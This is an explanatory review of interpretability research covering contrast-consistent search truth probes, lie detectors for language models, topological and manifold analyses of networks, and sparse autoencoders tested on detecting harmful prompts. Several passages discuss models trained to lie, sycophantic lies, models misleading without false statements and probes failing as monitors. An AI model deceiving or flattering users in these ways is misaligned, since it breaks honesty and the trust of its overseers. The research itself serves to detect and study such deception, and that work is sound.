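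Farquhar and colleagues say that PCA ignores consistency entirely, but this isn't quite right. Let $u$ and $v$ be the positions of the two normalized statements along some direction, each with an average of zero. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = \mathbb{E}[u^2] + \mathbb{E}[v^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]$$

This is large when the positions are extreme and opposite, which is roughly what the CCS loss rewards. EleutherAI, a research group, also interprets the last term as encouraging consistency under negation. So consistency may matter, but anyone who builds and normalizes the pairs gets most of the benefit from a much older method.

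### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, then showed that truth is far from the only thing that satisfies the loss. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Let the probe give the "Yes" statement a score of $h$ and the "No" statement a score of $1 - h$. The loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

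This probe has the lowest possible loss, but its answers depend only on whether the question contains a z. A second theorem shows that we can reverse any trained probe's answers on any set of questions without changing the loss, provided that we slightly correct the loss to treat scores near 0 and near 1 alike.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that any of them are linear or that training will find them. They remove the logical argument for CCS, but which feature CCS finds in practice is still an empirical question.

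To test whether these methods find beliefs, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts containing film reviews and randomly ended half with "Banana" and half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, the methods' accuracy at telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones fell to chance (50%). PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the 50 CCS runs did so perfectly.

Normalization didn't prevent this. Let $s$ be 1 if the statement calls the review positive and −1 if it calls it negative. Let $r$ be 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, and let $b$ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The statement is true when $s \times r = 1$. Normalization removes $s$ but leaves $s \times r$ and $s \times b$, which both change sign between the two statements, as the loss requires. If the activations contain a direction for each product, CCS will tend to find the more prominent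 one.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added a random opinion from her about each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, although the prompt didn't give her answer for those texts. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

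In a model trained to follow instructions, Alice's opinion affected the results only when the prompt repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected whether the prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched, rather than her opinion, though that match isn't truth either. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was present but less prominent.

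Their least artificial test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsupervised methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. Someone without labels would not have known which prompt to use.

### Trouble with "not"

CCS depends on negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried it on plain sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. One probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each were true. This probe had learned to detect "not" despite the normalization. Their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, says this happened with probes that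 had a hidden layer. Linear probes were no more accurate, at 53% to 56%.

Training probes with labels did not solve the problem. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negations of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the scientific facts and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to 53% to 60%.

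Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers, and the choice of layer matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts rank negated facts almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but handle them well in the middle layers. Some of the 2023 probes might therefore have worked at a better layer.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on layers, is that coherence alone can't identify truth because other features are coherent too. If most people believe a statement, they generally disbelieve its negation, so "what most people believe" can satisfy the loss as well as truth does.

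### Defenses and repairs

Burns anticipated part of this objection in 2022, when he argued that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and then pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Neither side has counted such features in a real model.

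Other researchers tried to repair the method. EleutherAI required paraphrases of a statement to get similar scores and allowed the use of some labels. The paraphrase requirement should eliminate features of wording, but not Alice's opinion, which stays the same when someone rewords the question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each one separately. This removes $s \times b$ if the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", but it removes the truth if they happen to correspond to favorable and unfavorable reviews.

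How often each answer is right also matters. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues used only datasets in which each answer was right half the time, which nobody can ensure without labels. If the right answer is "yes" nine times in ten, truth nearly coincides with the answer word, and normalization removes much of both.

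Some work on CCS continues, including *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which aims to make the method better understood and easier to apply. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still says the probe's score can be interpreted as "the model's internal estimate of the truth". Even if the probe has found truth, the score isn't a degree of belief because, as Levinstein and Herrmann noted, the confidence term pushes every score towards 0 or 1, however uncertain the model is.

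*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) retested CCS and found that it usually beat chance when nothing preceded the question. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation. This is discouraging because a monitor would have to work in those conditions.

### Truth-finding in 2025 and 2026

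Work toward the larger goal continued after CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, had a model generate its own training labels. Training on these labels matched training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking math solutions and judging helpfulness. But the paper also includes a task designed to be impossible, in which the "better" of two poems is the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. It can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model, a limitation that Farquhar and colleagues also found in CCS.

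*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that a combination of simple techniques recovers 83% to 100% of the gain from correct labels in the prompt. Such techniques may fail, according to the post, where people hold consistent, prominent beliefs that are wrong. Anthropic researchers then built datasets that lacked the convenient properties of the usual datasets, and no technique they tried performed reliably on any of the challenges.

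Probes trained with labels have done better, within limits. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found directions in Llama 3.3 70B that separated honest from dishonest statements in every domain tested, but only by training on all of those domains. Probes trained on fewer domains missed sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. *Did you lie* tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

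A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Listing the rivals

A low loss, or high accuracy on easy questions, is evidence for every feature that would have produced it. Before training a probe, researchers can list those features and find inputs on which they disagree. Take a question whose correct answer is no, although most people think it is yes. The table shows the scores that a probe would give if it perfectly tracked each feature:

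| What the probe tracks | "Yes" | "No" | Loss | How to tell it from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Popular opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ask about common misconceptions |
| The opinion of a character who shares the misconception | 1 | 0 | 0 | Vary the character's opinion at random |
| The answer word | 1 | 0 | 0 | Add negations and reword the answers |
| Being both true and widely believed | 0 | 0 | 1 | The loss already counts against it here |

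Levinstein and Herrmann list the last feature among the rivals, but a probe that applied it the same way to both statements would fail on any truth that few people believe.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe tracks the correct answer rather than the model's belief, which may be wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which they know that the model believes something false or says something it doesn't believe. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Some researchers create such cases by training models, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), where the models make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes can still recover the correct answers from these models. This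 shows that the probes don't merely repeat the model's output, but not that they would work on a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

Calling the result a belief requires further evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the truth. The accuracies reported for CCS are relevant only to the first condition.

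## Topology and manifolds: what does the description predict?

A layer with 500 neurons turns each input into 500 activations, which we can treat as one point in a 500-dimensional space. A dataset becomes a cloud of points. A network's weights also form a cloud if we group them into short lists and treat each list as a point. Some researchers have tried to explain networks by the shapes of these clouds. They often found real shapes, but a shape helps us understand a network only if we can use it to predict how the network will treat new inputs or respond to an intervention.

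### A disc inside a ring

Chris Olah, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, set out the idea in his essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). It starts from the hypothesis that natural data lie on manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. A classifier then has to separate tangled manifolds. Its layers gradually stretch and bend the space until a flat boundary can divide the classes.

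Olah's main example has two classes of points in a plane. Class A is a disc of radius 1/3, and class B is a ring around it with inner radius 2/3 and outer radius 1. Olah proved that a network of tanh layers, however deep, cannot classify these points perfectly unless some layer has at least three neurons.

The proof is for a layer with two neurons. If its weight matrix is invertible, the layer bends the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line can separate them. If the matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line, where some points of the disc land on points of the ring. With a third neuron, the layer can bend the plane into a bowl with the disc at the bottom, and a flat cut then separates the disc from the ring.

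Anyone can test this prediction by training a network that is two neurons wide. When Olah trained one, it failed as predicted, getting stuck at about 80% accuracy. But layers in practical networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and Olah noted that wider networks would handle his examples easily. His proof also doesn't cover ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, because ReLU can fold space.

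### Counting holes in a cloud of points

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, including its Betti numbers. The first, $\beta_0$, counts the shape's separate pieces, $\beta_1$ counts its loops, and $\beta_2$ counts its enclosed cavities. Olah's disc has $(\beta_0, \beta_1) = (1, 0)$ and his ring has $(1, 1)$.

Real data consist of separate points, which have no loops. Persistent homology therefore joins every pair of points closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and counts the resulting pieces and loops. It repeats the count for every joining distance. It treats features that last over a long range of distances as real and short-lived ones as noise.

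Suppose we sample Olah's ring at eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Neighboring points are 0.77 apart, so the loop appears at that distance. It disappears at 1.85, when triangles large enough to cover the center fill in. If we then remove one of the eight points, the loop doesn't appear until 1.41:

| Joining distance | Eight points: pieces, loops | One point removed: pieces, loops |
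|---|---|---|
| Below 0.77 | 8, 0 | 7, 0 |
| 0.77 to 1.41 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1.41 to 1.85 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Above 1.85 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Losing one point cuts the loop's lifetime from 1.08 to 0.43. Someone who looked only at a joining distance of 1 would conclude that the loop had disappeared.

### The shape of the weights

In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) applied these tools to the filters of convolutional networks. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, so it is a point in nine dimensions. They trained 100 networks on handwritten digits, collected 6,400 filters from the first layers, and kept the 30% in the most crowded regions. These filters formed a loop. Each one detects an edge, and the edge turns through a full circle as we go around the loop. Carlsson and others had already found the same loop in small patches of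 natural photographs.

The loop also appeared in 11 of the 12 layers they examined in VGG-16. In networks trained on small grayscale photographs, it did not appear in the first layer, where the filters formed five clusters. It did appear in the second layer when they kept only the most crowded 10% of filters. The share of filters they kept varied between analyses, and they chose one way of projecting the data partly because it often gave "the best-looking graphs". Because they had so much freedom in these choices, a loop in any one layer is weaker evidence than it seems, although a loop in so many layers is unlikely to be an accident.

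Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also ran an intervention, which was unusual for this kind of work. They fixed a network's first layer to filters spaced evenly around the loop, trained the rest on handwritten digits, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The network was 28% accurate, compared with 12% for one with random fixed filters and 11% for one trained normally. Guessing would score about 10%. But these filters are edge detectors at every angle, and people knew long before 2018 that edge detectors are useful for images. To show that the loop matters, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson would have had to compare these filters with edge detectors that leave out part of the loop.

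Other researchers wanted a single number to summarize a network's weights. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treated each layer as a graph in which every input connects to every output. They divided the absolute weights by the largest one in the network and added the connections in order from strongest to weakest. A connection counts only if it joins two groups that were separate until then. If $T$ is the set of weights that count, the layer's neural persistence, in its usual form, is

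$$\mathrm{NP} = \Big(1 + \sum_{w \in T}(1-w)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

In a layer with two inputs, two outputs and weights of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the three strongest connections join all four neurons, and the fourth adds nothing to the sum. So $\mathrm{NP} = \sqrt{1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.36} \approx 1.27$.

Rieck and colleagues proposed ending training when neural persistence stops growing. On pictures of clothing, their rule stopped training about half an epoch (half a pass through the training data) earlier than the standard method and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. It also needed no held-out data. They tried a simpler summary of all the weights too, but it never triggered a stop, and they concluded that neural persistence captures something that would otherwise stay hidden.

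Five years later, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, tested this by shuffling the weights within each layer, which destroys any structure in the connections but keeps their values. In the tiny layer above, shuffling can't change the result, because the three strongest connections always join everything. In real networks, it made no detectable difference in any of their 144 tests on layers after the first. Neural persistence in deep networks was therefore roughly a measure of the variance of the weights, which takes one line of code to compute. Using the variance instead to decide when to stop training added two epochs on average and gave slightly better accuracy.

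The shuffling did matter in the first layer and in networks with only one layer, so the measure does capture something. But Rieck and colleagues based their conclusion on beating one simple baseline, and a different one did about as well as their method. Girrbach and colleagues designed a replacement that takes the whole network into account. It was no better for deciding when to stop training, so they used it to detect corrupted images instead.

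### Holes that disappear through the layers

In *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim made the boldest claim, that networks work by simplifying the topology of their data. They built three artificial datasets with known Betti numbers: nine discs inside a larger disc with nine holes, nine pairs of interlocking rings, and nine sets of nested spheres. For each dataset and network design, they trained at least 30 networks until each network made no errors on the training points, then computed the Betti numbers of each class after every layer.

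The numbers nearly always fell to those of a single solid blob, and they fell fastest in ReLU networks. In exact arithmetic, a tanh layer like those in Olah's proof can't change the topology at all, so Naitzat and colleagues attributed the slower fall in tanh networks to rounding errors. They suggested that this difference helps explain why ReLU networks perform better, and that deep networks need many layers to simplify complicated data gradually.

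To get these numbers they had to choose a joining distance. For the artificial data they picked one that gave the right answer at the input and used it in every layer. This isn't possible for real data, whose Betti numbers nobody knows. For images of handwritten zeros, they reported three distances. The table shows the sum of the first three Betti numbers in a ReLU network:

| Joining distance | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
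|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 106 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network greatly simplifies the zeros at the shortest distance, but at the longest distance they are already as simple as they can be.

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, found a problem with the artificial data too. A layer can press the opposite sides of a ring so close together that they become neighbors. Persistent homology then no longer detects the loop, even though no two points have merged. Beshkov reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers with somewhat different samples, then used a method that counts two inputs as joined only if the network gives them exactly the same activations. By this measure, the Betti numbers fell much more gradually. He concluded that the earlier calculations had probably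 reflected changes in geometry, such as distances and curvature, more than changes in topology. His method also has errors, because it ignores regions of the input space that contain no data, and it needs a great deal of computation when inputs have many dimensions.

A more basic question is whether the fall matters. Two networks can both classify Olah's disc and ring perfectly. The first uses three tanh neurons to bend the plane into a bowl without tearing or folding it, so the ring still has one loop just before the final cut. The second uses ReLU neurons to replace each coordinate with its absolute value, a fold that Naitzat and colleagues describe. This places all four quarters of the plane on top of each other and turns the ring into an arc with no loop. The sum $|x_1| + |x_2|$ is below 0.48 everywhere on the disc and above 0.66 everywhere on the ring, so a straight cut separates them.

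The ring has Betti numbers of $(1, 1)$ in one network and $(1, 0)$ in the other, and neither network makes any mistakes. A final layer that draws a flat boundary needs the classes to be on opposite sides of it, however many holes they have. Removing holes is one way to separate the classes, which is probably why the Betti numbers tend to fall, but we can't tell from them how well a network works or how it will classify a new point.

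### The polytope lens

A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that switch on the same set of neurons form a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and within it the network reduces to one linear formula. For example, the two-pixel network used earlier to explain saliency maps has neurons $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + 2x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$, and its cat score is $2h_1 - h_2$. At the input $(2, 1)$ both neurons are on, and the score is $-x_1 + 5x_2$. At $(0, 1)$ the second neuron is off, and the score is $2x_1 + 4x_2$.

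Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed groups of neighboring polytopes as the basic units of a network, in place of neurons or directions. They worried that describing activations by direction leaves out their scale. When they scaled up an image classifier's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's prediction changed to "cheetah". A direction can therefore keep its meaning only within some range of scales, and they hoped that polytope boundaries would mark where that range ends.

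They wrote down three predictions and tested each one:

- Small regions of activation space should have a single meaning even where directions have several. Most of the clusters they found did have one meaning. But the directions they extracted with a standard method mostly had one meaning too, so this didn't give much reason to prefer polytopes.
- Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, by a small but statistically clear margin that grew in later layers. The difference was absent in an untrained network, so this result passes the random-weights test.
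- A classifier's answer should change where an activation crosses many boundaries as it grows or shrinks. This was only partly true. Boundaries were densest when they shrank an activation towards zero, but many of the changes happened when they enlarged it, in regions with few boundaries.

Leavitt and Morcos had asked for this kind of testing two years earlier. Black and colleagues also said they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they had found no way to break a polytope description into parts that people could understand separately.

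### Why the work stalled

Slow computation is the obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because neural persistence is quick to compute and ran into trouble anyway. Naitzat and colleagues could train any of their small networks in ten minutes or less, but computing a single Betti number took up to 30 minutes for a layer of 50 neurons, and choosing the joining distance took over 80 minutes. Even for the smallest of their artificial datasets, the calculations used 2,600 points, which can form up to 2.9 billion triangles. They considered standard photograph collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely out of reach.

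The use of toy data explains the stall less well. Three nested spheres are very different from language, but so are the triangle of features in "Toy Models of Superposition" and the small network that learned modular addition, and those studies led to much work on larger models. They gave researchers something definite to look for in those models, such as overlapping directions or waves of particular frequencies, whereas the topological studies suggested only that some number should fall.

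Sensitivity to measurement was a bigger problem. The handwritten zeros start with a complexity of either 525 or 1, depending on the joining distance, and Beshkov's choice of what counts as joined changes how quickly the holes disappear. These choices would matter less if the Betti numbers predicted something else that researchers could check, because they could then correct a joining distance that gave wrong predictions.

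The lack of such predictions seems to me the most important of the four reasons.

 

Nobody can say which of a network's answers would change if we removed one of seven loops in a layer's activations. Olah's assessment fits this explanation. In a May 2025 comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on his own, he wrote that he had tried hard to use topology to understand networks, but "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He had done better with directions and circuits that connect them.

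The information bottleneck, another general account of neural networks from the same period, failed more usefully. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that a network first absorbs information about its inputs during training and then discards what it doesn't need. They claimed that this second phase, compression, is why the network does well on new data. To measure the information, they sorted each neuron's activations into bins. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression came mostly from the tanh function. As weights grow, tanh pushes activations towards its limits of −1 and 1, where they fall into the same few bins, so the measured information drops. ReLU has no upper limit, and ReLU networks did well on new data without showing a compression phase. Tishby's side objected to how Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information, so this dispute was partly about measurement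 too. But Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had claimed that compression causes good performance, and a network that performs well without compressing is evidence against that. No comparable experiment could have counted against the topological account, because even a network whose Betti numbers fall slowly fits it.

### Weekdays, months and line breaks

Research on language models revived interest in shapes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reported that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. A single direction can't represent this arrangement, because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighboring days at opposite ends. The circle takes two directions, with each day at its own angle.

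This claim is more specific than "the activations contain a loop" because it includes what the position on the circle represents. The model's task, answering questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, depends on that position, so the researchers could test the claim by changing an activation's position on the circle. When they did, the model's answer changed to match.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen, Olah and colleagues, 2025) studied how a Claude model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the current line as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Attention layers then rotate this curve against a similar one for the line's full width to determine how much room is left. The researchers confirmed this account by changing the activations that carry the count. They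 also used it to find character sequences that disrupt the counting and make the model misjudge the line's length.

The older work made no predictions like the one about those illusions. Someone who knew only that the activations form a curve, or how many loops the curve has, could not have worked out which characters would confuse the model.

### Seven spokes

If a ring of weekdays represents continuous time, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. Adding "very early" or "very late" before a day shifted its activation towards the previous or the next day. In 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the seven days, moved activations along it, and saw the model's answers change smoothly from one day to the next.

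Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the claim in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They too moved activations along a curve through the seven days, but in layer 2 rather than near the end of the model, so that later layers could process the change. The model's behavior now changed in steps, hardly at all near a day and strongly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues' results probably looked smooth because they had made their change in layer 28, where activations translate almost directly into output words.

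Next, they looked for anything that the model might store in the gaps:

- Time of day. Stating a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the model had to predict an hour, pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed its prediction by about a minute. An equally large push along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.
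- Uncertainty. If a flight leaves sometimes on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation might be expected to sit between the two. Instead it stayed in line with one of the days and moved 21% to 27% closer to the center.
- Ordinary text. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered. But the surrounding text mostly shifted all seven days together, and once the researchers subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

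Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The evidence from ordinary text and from the predicted hour is strong. The steps are harder to interpret, because they take low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces an activation, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this link needs more study. Weekdays are also an easy case for their conclusion, since there are only seven. They left continuous properties such as color for later work.

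The model may not use the circle to do the arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition. Gupta and colleagues also cite work showing that circular arrangements can arise from correlations in the training data. A model can therefore contain a circle without using it, as with the grammatical properties that probes found.

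These corrections arrived within about two years, and they were possible because the original claims said what the shape stood for. The table compares the studies on this point:

| Study | What a position on the shape stands for | Behavior studied | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | The angle of an edge | Recognizing digits | Fixed the first layer's filters |
| Rieck and colleagues | Nothing specific | When to stop training | None |
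| Naitzat and colleagues | Nothing specific | Classification in general | None |
| Black and colleagues | Nothing specific | Classification in general | Enlarged and shrank activations |
| Engels and colleagues | The day or month | Calendar arithmetic | Changed the position on the circle |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Characters so far in the line | Breaking lines | Changed the count |
| Gupta and colleagues | The day, and possibly the time | Predicting the hour, among others | Moved activations around the ring |

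The oldest study in the table is more like the recent ones than the studies in between are. It had a variable, a task and an intervention, but the intervention could not separate the effect of the loop from that of the edge detectors on it.

### Has topology returned?

Work on manifolds is growing again. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* opens a series on how "neural geometry" will help people understand and control AI. Other papers from 2026 study how models represent degrees of belief, where intermediate values clearly mean something. They also study whether sparse autoencoders can recover manifolds at all, since they tend to break a curve into many separate pieces.

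Most of this research is geometry, however, and topological work has not revived with it. The recent studies rely on angles, distances and positions along a curve, which topology ignores. Work using persistent homology continues on a smaller scale, mostly on simple networks, as in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025). Beshkov argues that topology still matters for tasks that require a network to merge different inputs, but that describing the resulting changes takes a method like his, which excludes geometry.

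The days of the week show how little topology would add to the recent work. If we place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, persistent homology finds a single loop that lasts from a joining distance of 0.87 to 1.95. This long-lived loop correctly describes the arrangement, but it would be the same whether the model moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday or jumped between them. Researchers had to intervene on the model to find out which it does.

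## Sparse autoencoders: do they beat simpler methods?

The topological studies gave researchers few useful things to measure. Sparse autoencoders came with two metrics that anyone could compute, and much of the field worked on improving them from late 2023 to early 2025. But an autoencoder can score very well on both and still do worse than a simpler method at the tasks people want to use it for.

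### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$ from a model's layer and computes a much longer list $z$, most of which is zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, or one item in the dictionary, and $z$ lists how much of each item to add. In a typical setup, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, rewrote 2,304 activations as about 160 active items from a dictionary of 73,728. The standard training objective is to minimize the average of

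$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the amounts of all the items in use, weighted by $\lambda$.

Suppose the dictionary has three items, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activations are $(3, 4)$. We can rebuild them exactly from 3 of the first item and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the single item. It also makes that item's value slightly too small, since using 4.95 instead of 5 lowers the loss to 0.4975. Many later designs avoid this shrinkage by penalizing the number of active items rather than their size, or by keeping only the $k$ largest.

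Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild the model's activations and how few items they use. Using more items lowers the error, so a new design counted as progress if it had a lower error with the same number of active items. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the items from eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes on the newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

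Some people had complained about this early. When Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to one of its commercial models in May 2024, *EIS XIII* (2024) objected that the work gave striking examples but didn't show that the method could compete with other ways of diagnosing and debugging models.

### High scores without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a low error means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They invented 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time. They then trained autoencoders of four recent designs, setting the dictionary size and the number of active items to match the artificial data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered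 only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The feature frequencies help explain this. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance by learning only those. Such an autoencoder could miss a rare sign of deception. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so at least that version of the task was solvable. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200 features and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

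Researchers also scored autoencoders by how well a language model could label their items. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the random-weights test on this score. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 items from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens had activated the item. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones.

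These labels weren't necessarily wrong. A random network gives every occurrence of a word the same starting activations, so "active on the word 'river'" can be an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while items from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. The autoencoders were capturing something that training had added, but the average label score didn't show it.

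Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. In their main comparison, each dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single item (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact about something without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

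This result is weaker than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37 degrees. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, so these dictionaries could still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The score for prediction from a single item was 0.70 for both kinds of autoencoder. This is the score that the experiment discredits, because in a dictionary of tens of thousands of items, one will match almost any concept by luck.

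*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks, citing Heap and colleagues, and proposes a statistical test. Researchers would run the same analysis on $B$ random copies of a network and count the copies, $m$, that score at least as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random copies do as well as the trained model, then $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. The paper applied this test to its film-review probes. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies. The paper ran no autoencoders, so its case against them depends on the experiments of Heap and colleagues.

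### Detecting harmful intent

None of these scores measure performance on a task that people outside interpretability care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on such a task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help people understand whether a model was faking good behavior, autoencoders should already make something easier. They also thought autoencoders might have an advantage on this task, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful autoencoder features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

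The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying, and by rewriting some prompts so that they looked harmful but weren't. For example, asking how many words are in a dangerous request is harmless. This gave 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 examples, drawn from different collections, used jailbreaks and rewrites that the probes had not been trained on.

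All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A dense linear probe, which can use every activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using only the best single dictionary item could not fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 items fit them and did almost perfectly on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to beat it.

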